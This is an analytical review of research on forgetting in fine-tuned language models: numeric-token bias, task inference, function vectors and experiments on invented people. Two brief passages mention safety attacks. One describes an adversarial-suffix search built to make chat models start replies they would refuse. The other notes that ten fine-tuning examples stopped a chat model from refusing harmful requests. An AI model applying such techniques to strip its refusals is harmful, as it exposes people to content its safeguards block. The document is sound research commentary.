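| LLaVA-OneVision, general benchmarks | 76.4 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 65.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, general benchmarks | 59.8 | 48.9 | 37.2 | 49.7 | 52.7 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, general benchmarks | 77.9 | 70.0 | 15.3 | 50.8 | 71.5 | 60.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, birds | 53.7 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 88.0 | 86.9 |
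| LLaVA-NeXT, birds | 32.6 | 84.8 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, birds | 81.4 | 93.5 | 0.2 | 12.1 | 92.6 | 92.4 |

All three models did much worse on the general benchmarks after training on counting, then recovered much of the loss after training on medical questions. LLaVA-OneVision lost nearly 14 points and regained 11 of them. The largest swing was in Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on birds, which fell from 93.5% to 0.2%, far below the 3% expected from guessing. It returned to 92.6% two tasks later, although neither task involved identifying birds. The model had scored 81.4% before the bird training, so it recovered nearly everything that training had taught it.

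Both tasks that caused large drops in LLaVA-OneVision, counting and clocks, have numbers as answers. The researchers also trained a fresh copy of that model on each task separately. Scores on the general benchmarks fell by 9 points after training on counting and 5.4 after clocks, but by less than one point after each of the other three tasks. The amount of learning doesn't explain the difference, since accuracy on birds rose by 37 points with no measurable harm.

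The scores on individual benchmarks support the same conclusion. After training on counting, Qwen2.5-VL scored below 0.5% on the four multiple-choice benchmarks but still scored 54% on ChartQA, where many answers are numbers. The pattern didn't hold when Zhu and colleagues trained only part of each layer of the same model. In that run, the ChartQA score dropped to zero as well.

### Measuring the pull toward numbers

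To see whether counting had shifted the model's outputs in general, Zhu and colleagues asked it for captions, which normally contain few numbers. They used the same 100 images throughout, and a list of 38 number tokens: the ten digits and words such as "two", "Ten" and "million". As the model wrote a caption, they looked at each position and noted the probability of the likeliest number token, whether or not the model went on to choose it. They averaged these probabilities over the caption and then over all the images. The result is the numeric-token bias:

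$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{j=1}^{L_i}\max_{v \in C}\; p(v \mid \text{image } i,\ \text{first } j-1 \text{ tokens})$$

Here *N* is the number of images, *L<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens in caption *i*, and *C* is the list of number tokens.

If the highest number-token probabilities at the four positions of an invented caption, "There are 2 boots", are 0.01, 0.02, 0.95 and 0.02, the caption's bias is their average, 0.25. A ten-token caption with a single number would have a bias of about 0.1. The measure therefore rises when captions become shorter, as well as when numbers become more likely.

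The researchers trained LLaVA-OneVision on counting with five methods. They measured the bias at several points during training and compared it with the average score on the general benchmarks. The Spearman rank correlation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that a higher bias always went with a lower score, and so with more forgetting.

The captions also changed. In one run, the model at first described a photo as "A pair of knitted boots with orange soles". After learning to count, it wrote "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange". After the medical questions, it wrote "Knit boots with white and orange trim". In another run, it described a bed as "There is 1 pillows in this image". Zhu and colleagues note that the counting answers in the training data followed the same sentence pattern. The model could still recognise boots, pillows and colours, but had begun to answer requests for descriptions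 with counts. These are only a few selected examples, though, and recognising boots is much easier than most of the questions in the benchmarks.

Finally, the researchers tracked the bias through the first three tasks. In the runs with the most forgetting, it rose sharply during training on counting, as the benchmark scores fell. It then receded during training on the medical questions, as the scores recovered. The recovery was incomplete, perhaps because the medical questions had introduced a smaller bias. The recovery also didn't depend on this task order. When the researchers put counting fourth and birds last, the scores recovered after the bird training.

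### Does the bias cause the forgetting?

The correlation of 0.84 is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the measurements come from successive points in the same training runs, and both bias and forgetting tend to grow during a run. Anything else that grew with training, such as the total change in the weights, might show a similar correlation.

The reversal is better evidence because the bias and the forgetting both went down while the model continued training, this time on medical questions. If training damage only accumulated, we would not expect this. But the medical training changed many other things about the model, and one of those could have both restored the scores and lowered the bias.

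Zhu and colleagues also tested whether freezing some of a model's weights reduces the forgetting. They chose one set in each layer that earlier research suggested has an especially direct influence on which words come out. If a shift in the outputs causes the forgetting, freezing these weights should reduce both the bias and the damage while still letting the model learn to count. This worked in LLaVA-OneVision, which counted equally accurately with and without the freeze (71.5%) but scored 76.3% on the general benchmarks with it, compared with 72.2% without it. Later work on prevention builds on this kind of selective training.

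The researchers also tried training only some of the model's layers. The language part of LLaVA-OneVision has 28 layers, and they had found that most of the change in its outputs came from the last four or five. When they froze the last five and trained the other 23, the model learned about as well as before, and the drop after training on counting was much smaller. When they trained only the last five, the model learned little and forgot little. The second result is a bit surprising, since a simple preference for numbers ought to be easy to learn in the layers that contribute most to the change.

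These interventions make it likely that a shift in the outputs causes much of the forgetting after training on counting. They don't isolate the effect of the number outputs, because freezing weights also limits every other kind of change. A more direct test would lower the probability of number tokens when the model answers a multiple-choice question. If the model then gave the right letters, that would show that number tokens had been outranking them.

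Even then, answer format would not account for all the forgetting in these experiments. LLaVA-NeXT lost 11 points on the general benchmarks after training on birds, before any training on counting. On one of those benchmarks, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams called AI2D, its accuracy dropped from 71.6% to 54%, although it had just been trained to answer multiple-choice questions with letters.

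## Why does an instruction stop calling up an ability the model still has?

Some wrong replies answer a different question, so the error has little to do with answer format. For example, one model replied "Health and Wellness" when asked whether one sentence followed from another.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed a general explanation for such mistakes in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). In their account, a language model first infers which task a prompt sets and then applies the matching ability. Fine-tuning biases the inference toward tasks like those in the new training data, so the model stops using old abilities it still has. Sun and colleagues credit them with confirming this on synthetic data and small transformers (transformers are the networks behind most language models). Sun and colleagues set out to test it directly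 in larger models.

### Inferring the task, then doing it

In their study of rebounds, Jiang and colleagues express the two steps as probabilities. They use an integral over a continuous range of possible tasks, but a sum over separate tasks shows the idea:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid x)\; P(y \mid x, t)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, and *t* is a task the model might take the prompt to set. The first factor is the probability that the model infers task *t*, and the second is the probability that it then gives answer *y*.

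Suppose a model recognises an entailment question 95% of the time and answers correctly in 90% of those cases. Its score is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. After training on topic classification, it recognises the question only 5% of the time and names a topic the rest of the time. Its score falls to 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%, although it can still judge entailment as well as before.

The equation holds for any model if we define "task" loosely enough, so it proves nothing by itself. The empirical claim is that fine-tuning mainly changes the first factor. If that is true, a prompt that helps the model recognise the task, without helping it answer the question, should restore the correct answers.

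### Bare knowledge and instructions

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in a chat model in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, an earlier paper by much of the same group. They trained Llama2-7B-Chat on six of the TRACE tasks with LoRA and tested it on each question in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model continues a text, such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the instruction form, it has to choose Tokyo from a numbered list and give its number.

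By the end of the sequence, average accuracy on four general tests not used in training had fallen by 10.24 points in the instruction form but risen by 1.93 points in the knowledge form. The researchers concluded that the model had lost some of its ability to follow instructions but little or none of its knowledge.

They scored both forms by checking which of the allowed answers the model gave the highest probability, so replies in the wrong format can't explain the drop. The model could still have lost points by favouring one option regardless of the question.

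The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Elsewhere in the paper, a plain run lost only about 4 points on the same four tests after training on the same six tasks with new LoRA matrices for each.

Sun and colleagues object that the comparison mixes two settings, since the fine-tuning used instructions and the knowledge test used text completion. The criticism is fair because completing a sentence with "Tokyo" doesn't require the model to read a list, compare the options and report a number. A model could lose that skill entirely and still complete the sentence. In another set of tasks in the 2024 paper, the instruction form requires the last word of a list in Spanish, while the knowledge form requires only the last word, so a model that had forgotten Spanish would pass the knowledge test.

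The result is good evidence that the model retained the facts, but it doesn't show whether the model also retained the ability to answer instructed questions. Showing that requires keeping the instruction the same in both tests.

### Starting the model's answer for it

Sun and colleagues kept the instruction the same and changed the text after it. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B on 15 classification tasks in a row, such as judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A larger model, Llama3.1-70B-Instruct, had written a rationale (an explanation of the answer) for each example.

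Qwen2-0.5B lost an average of 53 points on earlier tasks, Mistral-7B lost 30, and Llama2-13B lost 13. Sun and colleagues conclude that larger models resist forgetting better, but they trained all the weights of the smallest model and used LoRA for the others, so size was not the only difference.

After the last task, the researchers returned to MNLI and RTE, two entailment tasks that the models had largely forgotten. They started the model's reply with the first part of the correct rationale and let the model continue. One opening begins "To establish the logical relationship between the two sentences, we must analyze". The opening identifies the task without revealing the answer.

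Scores rose as the researchers supplied more of the rationale, and eventually returned to their earlier levels. But a long enough piece of a correct rationale will reveal the answer. To measure how often this happened, they cut off 100 rationales from each task at various points and asked GPT-4o whether the answer followed directly from the remaining text. The table's second column shows the share of the rationale that each model needed for a steady recovery on both tasks. The third shows the proportion of openings of that length that revealed the answer.

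| Model | Share of rationale needed | Openings that gave the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 40% | 24.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 50% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 70% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 80% | Not measured |

With 20% of the rationale, fewer than 5% of the openings gave away the answer, and Sun and colleagues treat only openings up to this length as safe. With openings of this length, the 7B and 13B models recovered some of their performance but not all of it. The best result was for Llama2-13B on RTE, which returned to its earlier level with 30% of the rationale, a length at which 13% of the openings gave away the answer.

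Full recovery in Mistral-7B and Qwen2-0.5B is weak evidence of what the models remembered, because they could mostly have read the answer from the text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment alone can't distinguish failing to use an ability from losing it.

Even the short openings may have helped in ways that the check missed. GPT-4o checked whether the answer followed without further reasoning, so an opening that merely made one answer more likely would have passed. The larger model also had the correct answer when it wrote the rationales, which may have influenced which details it mentioned first. A useful test would give the same 20% to a model that had never learned the task. If its score rose by as much, the openings would be teaching the task rather than reminding the model of it. Sun and colleagues don't report such a test.

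### Meaningless suffixes

In their second experiment, they let the model write the whole reply and added a string of tokens after the instruction. An automatic search found the string by repeatedly swapping tokens for others that made a chosen opening of the reply more probable. The resulting strings look like gibberish, mostly exclamation marks with a few stray words such as "Fifth", "April" or "Shadow".

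For each task, the researchers picked 100 questions that the model had answered correctly before forgetting and incorrectly afterward. They searched for a separate suffix for each question, and with these suffixes the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Mistral-7B answered all of its MNLI questions correctly and an average of about 95% on QQP, a task that involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

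Sun and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the models had kept their abilities, since the suffixes contain no information about the task. But the search that produced the suffixes did use information about the task. Zou and colleagues developed the search method in 2023 to attack chat models by finding suffixes that make them begin replies they would normally refuse to give. If the method can make a model write almost any opening, getting the right answer this way may not show that the model had kept the ability.

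How serious this problem is depends on the opening that the search was aiming for, and Sun and colleagues tried three:

- **The correct answer, followed by a promise of reasons.** Here the search simply makes the right label more probable. It could succeed with a model that knows nothing about the task, so a high recovery rate is very weak evidence.
- **The first 20% of the larger model's rationale.** This is much better, because the model has to write the rest of the rationale and reach an answer by itself. According to the GPT-4o check, few of these openings gave the answer away.
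- **The first 20% of the rationale the model itself wrote before forgetting.** The model again has to finish the reasoning, but the GPT-4o check didn't cover these openings. The printed example includes the words "which implies the presence and involvement of a doctor", which already sounds like part of an argument for one answer.

Recovery rates above 90% are also less impressive than they sound, because these tasks have only two or three possible answers. If a suffix only made the model choose a valid label again, guessing would recover about a third of the MNLI questions and half of the RTE or QQP questions. On the two-option tasks, some of the original errors were presumably the other valid label, so any suffix that made the model switch labels would correct them. Guessing would still fall well short of 90%.

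The paper lacks two controls that would help settle the matter. The first would run the same search with wrong answers, or openings that lead to them, as the target. If the model gave the wrong answers just as reliably, its right answers would be little evidence that it still had the ability. The second would run the search on a model that never learned the task. A single suffix that worked for every question in a task would be stronger evidence, since it couldn't contain a separate hint for each one.

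The wording of the recovered rationales is another reason for caution. Sun and colleagues compared them with the rationales the model wrote before forgetting, using ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNLI, the rationales written after forgetting scored 0.28 without a suffix and 0.29 with one, while paraphrases of the old rationales scored 0.66. The suffixes changed the answers but did not bring back explanations similar to the old ones, and the researchers note that the model still tended to use words from the newer task.

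At least the larger models probably kept some of their ability. The main evidence from the two experiments is that short openings helped and the models had to finish the reasoning themselves. The experiments don't support the stronger conclusion that the models forgot nothing.

### Weaker links to the instruction

If the model still has the ability, the way the instruction calls it up must have changed. Sun and colleagues looked for the change in attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to move information from one token to another. For each layer, they estimated how much the attention links between the instruction and the rationale affected the model's predictions. To do this, they scaled each link from zero to its actual strength in 20 steps and added up its effect across the steps.

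The researchers first gave the forgetful model both correct and incorrect rationales for the same MNLI questions. The links to the instruction mattered less for the incorrect rationales, especially in the early layers. Results on RTE were similar. They conclude that pseudo forgetting happens because the model relies less on the instruction.

The weak links between the instruction and the rationale could also be a result of the model's error rather than its cause. A rationale about health and wellness has little to do with an instruction about entailment, so we would expect weak links between them whatever made the model write it. The measurement shows that the model was ignoring part of the instruction when it went wrong, but not that this caused the error.

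In a second comparison, the researchers measured the gap between the score for the model's own rationale and the score for the correct one, using the same models before and after forgetting. The gap was generally larger after forgetting, though it was smaller in some layers. Because they used the absolute size of the gap, this result doesn't by itself show that the models relied less on the instruction. The gap shrank when they mixed old examples into the training, and they later used a related measure to decide how much of each old task to replay.

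The study does not establish when during training the links begin to weaken, or why. Other researchers look for the inferred task itself inside the network.

### What is a function vector?

A model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any training, which is called in-context learning. If the prompt reads "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", the model will probably continue with "dirty". The examples must have left a trace somewhere in the network that means roughly "give the opposite".

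Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found such a trace and called it a function vector. It is a list of numbers that makes the model carry out a particular task when added to the network's internal state. They looked for it in the attention heads, the small units in each layer that move information between tokens.

To extract the vector for antonyms, they first ran the model on many prompts with correct examples and recorded the average output of each head at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small". These prompts no longer show what the task is, and the model does much worse. Finally, while the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced the output of one head with its average from the good prompts and measured the effect on the right answer:

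$$\text{effect of a head} = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head replaced}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

A large effect means the head carries information about the task. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's effect over many tasks and kept the 10 heads with the highest averages, out of 448 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of these heads' average outputs on the good antonym prompts.

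They then gave GPT-J single words with no examples or instructions, and added the function vector about a third of the way through the network. Average accuracy on six simple tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only questions that each model could answer when given ten examples, so they show how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out.

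The vector starts a task but doesn't carry it out. Adding it works in the early or middle layers but has much less effect in the late ones, which suggests that later layers perform the task. This fits the idea that the model first infers the task and then applies an ability, at least for tasks as simple as finding an antonym or a capital city.

### Function vectors after fine-tuning

Jiang and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same method but included the instruction with each example, and called the result an instruction vector. After the TRACE training, Llama2-7B-Chat's accuracy on CommonsenseQA had fallen to 3%. Adding the instruction vector from the original model raised it to 49%.

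The vector extracted from the fine-tuned model worked almost as well, raising accuracy to 47%. So the fine-tuned model could still form a usable signal for the task when given examples, and its later layers could still respond to that signal, but the instruction alone had apparently stopped producing it.

Some of this recovery may be in format, since 3% is far below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The vector may have made the model answer with a letter again. But a change in format alone wouldn't raise the score to 47%, so the model must also have recovered some ability to choose the right option.

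Jiang and colleagues later tracked function vectors through whole training sequences in four models. After each new task, they extracted the vector for an old task again and calculated its cosine similarity to the original. The similarity usually fell when the score on the old task fell, and tended to rise when the score rebounded. In one sequence, similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short text.

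That figure rests on only a few training stages, but the researchers found a similar relationship when they combined 40 measurements per task from different models and sequences. It held for three of the four tests, the exception being object counting, where scores mostly didn't fall. Two simpler measures, the distance the weights had moved and the similarity of the last layer's internal state, tracked forgetting much less well. This fits the view that forgetting depends less on how much a network changes than on whether the change affects how it recognises a task.

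Forgetting was also worse when the new task's function vector was less like the old task's, whereas earlier research on smaller networks had found that similar tasks interfere more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to build new functions without overwriting old ones, but that very different new functions make the right one harder to find.

To test whether the shifts cause forgetting, researchers added the original function vector for HellaSwag to the fine-tuned models, which raised the score by an average of 7.3 points. Subtracting the vector of the task the model had just learned raised one HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1.

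The subtraction result is stronger evidence that the model still has the ability, because subtraction only weakens the signal for the new task and gives the model no information about the old one. If the ability had been erased, weakening the new task's signal should not bring it back.

The gains are probably somewhat overstated, at least in the first experiment. The researchers added the vector at five layers and reported the best result, and a gain of 7.3 points amounts to only about 14 questions. They found that random vectors had almost no effect, but they tested this on the original model and not on the fine-tuned ones.

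Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them. In terms of the equation, *P*(*t* | *x*) changes and *P*(*y* | *x*, *t*) mostly stays the same. The interventions are better evidence for the first claim than for the second, because they recovered only part of the lost performance. The remaining loss could reflect either a crude intervention or real damage to the ability.

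### Examples in the prompt

In both of Jiang and colleagues' studies, fine-tuned models often did worse with solved examples in the prompt than without them. This is unexpected if the models' problem is that they can't tell from an instruction which task they face, because examples should make the task clear. After Llama2-7b-chat learned five classification tasks, its HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10 points without examples, but with five examples it fell from 59% to 24%, about what it would get by guessing among the four endings.

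The researchers think the model had become so biased toward the new tasks that it misread even a prompt full of examples. Another possible reason is that the fine-tuning used single questions, so a long prompt with several solved ones had become unfamiliar. Either way, an ability isn't necessarily gone just because examples fail to bring it back.

A model may also recognise a task in different ways depending on whether the prompt gives examples or an instruction. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt and compared the 20 most important attention heads for each. The two sets had seven heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and only four in Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were again simple, such as naming a country's capital.

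This limits what the forgetting studies can show. Jiang and colleagues' 2025 study extracts its vectors from prompts with examples, so a change in a vector is only indirect evidence about why a plain instruction fails. The 2024 version also includes the instruction, which makes its evidence more direct, but its vectors still depend on examples.

Davidson and colleagues also found that vectors extracted from instructions work much better in models that have had instruction tuning and similar training, while those extracted from examples already work in purely pretrained models. On HellaSwag, performance with examples suffered more than performance with instructions, although this finding might lead us to expect further fine-tuning to damage the response to instructions first, since the model learned it last.

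### Does the vector represent the task or the format?

A function vector may also encode the expected form of the answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used open and multiple-choice questions to extract vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, from two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. The vectors for the same relation in the two formats were nearly at right angles, so by this measure they had almost nothing in common.

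In one test, Llama 3.1 70B had to continue after the word "salty". Adding the antonym vector taken from open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Adding the antonym vector taken from multiple-choice questions instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts were letters in brackets.

So when a function vector shifts during fine-tuning, the model may be inferring a different task, or the same task with a different kind of answer. Jiang and colleagues used the same types of prompt before and after training, so a change in the prompts can't be the cause, but the answer format the model infers could still have changed. Their CommonsenseQA experiment has the same ambiguity. Removing the instruction vector from a model that had been answering well reduced accuracy from 52% to 0%, again well below chance.

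Opiełka and colleagues also found heads that represent a relation in much the same way whatever the prompt's format. Almost none of these were among the heads that make up function vectors. They couldn't start a task by themselves, but they could strengthen one that the prompt had already suggested. A fine-tuned model might therefore still represent the old task correctly in these heads while the function-vector heads, which start the task, respond to something else. Opiełka and colleagues didn't study fine-tuning, but comparing the two sets of heads before and after training on a new task would test this directly.

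## What happens inside a model when a task is lost within 150 training steps?

Researchers can't easily tell exactly what a model trained on internet text had learned before it forgot something, or how much an old task and a new one have in common. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on facts about invented people, so they knew every fact the model could have learned and when each one first appeared in training.

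### A world of invented people

The data describe 200,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. The researchers drew these at random from fixed lists, including 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 companies. The attributes are independent of each other, except that the employer determines its city. Some combinations are absurd, such as someone born in 1900 working for a company founded in 2000, but this doesn't affect a model that starts with random weights.

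Each person has five short biographies. Each biography lists the six attributes in random order, using sentence templates drawn from a pool of 50 per attribute. Training had three stages.

| Stage | People | Training text | Updates of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | First 100,000 | Biographies | 80,000 |
| Task 0 | First 50,000 of the same people | Questions and answers | 62,500 |
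| Task 1 | 20,000 new people | Questions and answers | 62,500 |

In Task 0, the model learns to answer questions about half of the people it read about in pretraining. The researchers held out the other half to test whether the model had learned to answer questions in general or had only memorised the answers in Task 0. Task 1 uses the same six questions about people the model has never read about, so it has to learn their attributes from the answers.

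Zheng and colleagues point out that real tasks like those in TRACE may share knowledge with each other or with the pretraining text, so a model whose score recovers may have relearned something. In the invented world, by contrast, Curtis Chase Emley's birthday is unrelated to anyone else's. If the model gives the right birthday for a person who was not in its latest training data, it must have stored that fact earlier.

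### The collapse and the recovery

The model's accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% at the start of Task 1 to about 10% after 150 updates. Each update used 48 questions, so by then the model had seen 7,200 questions about the new people, or 6% of the total. Accuracy on Task 0 then rose slowly to about 20% over the remaining 62,350 updates.

Zheng and colleagues doubted that so little training could have erased facts about so many people. To check, they took saved copies of the model from throughout the three stages, trained each copy for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps of Task 1 recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and a copy from the end of Task 1 recovered to 96%.

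Copies of the model from early in pretraining serve as a control, to check that the retraining itself isn't supplying the answers. Retraining can teach a copy how to answer questions, but not the birthdays of people in the other half, so a copy that had not yet learned those birthdays should still score close to zero.

The employer's city could leak, because a model that has just relearned where someone works could infer the city. This matters only if the split put questions about the same person in both halves. If the questions were split at random, the leak would affect about a sixth of the test, far too little to explain a score near 100%.

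The researchers measured the collapse with soft first-token accuracy, which is the average probability that the model gives to the first token of the right answer. They measured the recovery with exact match instead.

A soft score of 10% therefore doesn't mean that the model answered one question in ten correctly. The model could give the right token a probability of only 10% and still rank it first. It could also score above zero without having learned anything about the person, because birthdays begin with one of 12 months and 115 of the 300 universities have names starting with "University of". A model that had learned only how common each first token is would score about 8% on birthdays and 15% on universities.

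Exact match allows a fairer comparison at the end of Task 1, when the model scored 11% before recovery training and 96% after it. If it started near 100%, it had lost about 89 points, and recovery training restored 85 of them. The other four may be genuine loss, or the recovery training may have been too short to restore everything.

### How much does the recovery prove?

The result is strong evidence that the facts were still in the weights, but it doesn't show that a little retraining would have been enough to recover them. In their conference slides, Zheng and colleagues say the recovery needed "a small amount of Task 0 data", but it used half of Task 0, which is 150,000 questions. With the same batch size as before, that would take about 3,100 updates, roughly 20 times as many as the collapse took.

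The recovery also doesn't prove that the model stores task alignment separately from its facts. Hinton and Plaut's network, which was trained on random pairings, recovered in a similar way, although it had only one task and so no separate question-answering skill to restore. Each fact about the invented people may likewise be spread across many weights, so that retraining on some facts helps restore the rest.

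Answer format cannot explain the collapse either, because the questions and the form of the answers are the same in both tasks. If the model lost its task alignment, it lost something other than the ability to recognise a question about a birthday or write a date.

One plausible explanation is that the model became less confident in what it recalled. After Task 0, it probably answered every question confidently, so it would name wrong cities for people it had never seen, and training penalises confident errors heavily. The quickest way to reduce the loss on all 20,000 new people at once is to rely less on the name and spread the probability over many plausible cities. This would make the model's answers about the people in Task 0 worse without erasing any facts. Checking whether the right answers still ranked highly after 150 steps would help to test this idea.

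Palit and colleagues suggest that a common shift toward the new answers may be one concrete form of lost task alignment. But their experiment had no separate question-answering stage, and recall collapsed suddenly only when the new people's answers came from a range that the forgotten facts didn't use. Recall declined slowly when the new answers came from the full range. Zheng and colleagues drew old and new attributes from the same lists, which is closer to the slow-decline case, so a shift toward the new answers probably doesn't fully explain the 150-step collapse.

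### Is there anything special about 150 steps?

Training can be briefly unstable when it starts on new data, and this instability might have caused the collapse. Zheng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with different learning rates, which set the size of each update, and with two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into updates. SGD follows the gradient directly, while AdamW adjusts each weight's update size. The table shows roughly when the spurious forgetting appeared.

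| Optimiser | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.000005 | 200 |
| AdamW | 0.000001 | 600 |
| AdamW | 0.0000005 | 1,000 |
| SGD | 0.0001 | 3,000 |
| SGD | 0.00005 | 6,000 |

Smaller updates delayed the forgetting but did not prevent it, so a shock at the start of training is an unlikely cause. With SGD, halving the learning rate doubled the number of steps before the task was lost, which suggests that the weights had to move about the same distance each time. The 150-step figure depends on the training settings, and even the run in the table with the main experiment's optimiser and learning rate took about 200 steps to lose the task.

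The amount of new material matters more. In another set of runs, the model learned five new tasks in a row, with 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 people in each. It showed little forgetting of any kind when there were very few new people, and forgot more as the number rose. The researchers think that a model can absorb a small task without changing its weights much.

How much harm new examples do may depend on what they teach. Training on 120 questions about twenty people did little harm here, whereas ten examples were enough to stop LLaMa-2-7B-Chat from refusing harmful requests. Those ten examples taught the model to obey, which directly opposed its earlier training to refuse.

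Forgetting also occurred when Task 1 used a different question format, in which the model had to give two attributes at once, such as "May 28, 1952 # Elk Grove, CA". The collapse therefore happens with or without a change of format.

### The loss landscape

Zheng and colleagues examined the model in three ways, starting with its loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Each possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point on a map, where the height of the ground is the loss and training moves the model downhill. The full map has one dimension for every weight, so the researchers plotted a flat slice through it.

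One axis of the slice is the direction in which the weights moved during the first 150 steps of Task 1, and the other is the direction in which they moved afterward. In essence, each point on the slice has the loss

$$L(a,b) = L\big(W_0 + a\,(W_{150}-W_0) + b\,(W_{\text{end}}-W_{150})\big)$$

where *W*<sub>0</sub>, *W*<sub>150</sub> and *W*<sub>end</sub> are the weights at the start of Task 1, after 150 steps and at the end. Setting *a* and *b* to zero gives the starting model, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives the model after 150 steps, and *a* = *b* = 1 gives the final model. The researchers calculated the loss on both tasks across the slice.

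During the first stage, the loss on Task 1 falls steeply while the loss on Task 0 rises steeply. The training path then turns sharply toward the point of lowest loss on Task 1. In this second stage, the loss on Task 0 dips slightly before rising again. The researchers suggest that the model first learns how to answer the new questions, which also helps a little with the old ones, and then stores facts about the new people, which interferes with the old facts.

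Mixing old examples into Task 1 training, known as replay, did not prevent the early loss of alignment. Task 0 loss still rose for the first 150 steps, before training moved in a direction that suited both tasks.

The maps show when the two tasks conflict, but they cover only a small part of the possible weights. The average loss on the two tasks never falls below about 0.8 on the slice for ordinary training. The replay runs reached weights that handled both tasks much better, so good solutions exist outside that slice. The conflict at the start may therefore come from the path that training takes rather than from a basic incompatibility between the tasks.

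### The angles between weight updates

The researchers next asked whether different periods of training change the weights in the same directions. They compared the total change in a weight matrix over one period, ΔA, with the total change over another, ΔB.

A matrix turns one list of numbers into another. For a matrix that writes into the model's internal state, which has 768 numbers per token, they found the main directions in which each change could alter that state. They kept enough directions to account for 99% of the variance. They then projected each direction *u* of ΔB onto the space spanned by the directions of ΔA, which gives the closest match to *u* within that space, and measured the angle between the two:

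$$\theta = \arccos \lVert P_A u \rVert$$

Here *P<sub>A</sub>* is the projection and *u* has length 1. They averaged the angles over all the directions of ΔB. An average near zero means that both periods changed the state in the same space, while one near 90 degrees means that they changed it in almost entirely separate spaces.

The angles between different periods of pretraining were small. Task 0 mostly used the same space as pretraining, except in the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. The first 150 steps of Task 1 used nearly the same space as Task 0, but the later steps used a distinctly different one, especially in the input embeddings and the bottom layers, which process the text first. The researchers conclude that the first 150 steps undo the alignment that Task 0 created, and that the bottom layers are crucial to it. They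 therefore propose freezing those layers.

But two updates can lie in the same space without one reversing the other, since they may point in the same direction or at right angles. Showing a reversal would require measuring whether the early updates of Task 1 pointed in the opposite direction to those of Task 0.

The early updates seem to do more than reverse Task 0. When Zheng and colleagues ran the early stage of Task 1 ten times, the update directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.4, whereas a pure reversal would have pointed the same way every time. The similarity is still far higher than chance would produce in so many dimensions. If each direction is a shared part plus unrelated noise, the shared part accounts for about 40% of its squared length.

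Small angles can also arise by chance if ΔA has many directions. A random direction will be about 45 degrees from their span if they cover half of the 768 dimensions, and about 17 degrees from it if they cover 700. Pretraining is long and varied, so its updates may span much of the space, and almost any later update would seem to overlap with them. Comparing the angles with those for random updates of the same rank would show how much of the overlap exceeds chance.

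### The movement of features

Finally, the researchers examined features, the internal states that the model computes at each layer as it reads a question. They compared the features for the same people and attributes between pairs of saved copies of the model. For each pair, they plotted the features along the direction of the average movement between the two copies and along the leading principal component, the direction in which the earlier copy's features varied most.

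If the features move at right angles to the leading component, the researchers argue, their original arrangement may survive, and reversing the movement could restore it. They compared four periods:

| Period | Movement along the leading component |
|---|---|
| All of Task 0 | Large |
| Task 1, steps 100 to 150 | Large |
| Task 1, step 200 to the end | Large |
| All of Task 1 | Almost none |

The changes within Task 1 thus largely cancelled out. The researchers conclude that both tasks lead the model to represent questions in a similar way, so the tasks' alignments are not fundamentally opposed. The movements also seemed to start in the bottom layers and spread upward, which fits the angle results.

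How far the features move along the leading component is a poor guide to what the model can answer or recover. Over the whole of Task 1, the features hardly moved along it, but exact-match accuracy on Task 0 was still only 11% at the end, so whatever was blocking the old answers must lie in other directions. Between steps 100 and 150 the features moved a lot, but retraining could still restore nearly everything.

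One reason may be that the leading component has little to do with individual people. The model answers six kinds of question, so the largest differences between its features may be those that separate dates from cities and companies. The component's direction could stay fixed even if the model confused everyone's birthdays, and it could also move without the model losing any personal details.

### A theory of harmless updates

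Zheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for how the features can change without any loss of knowledge. They replace the transformer with a stack of *L* simple layers:

$$X^l = (W^l + I)\,X^{l-1}$$

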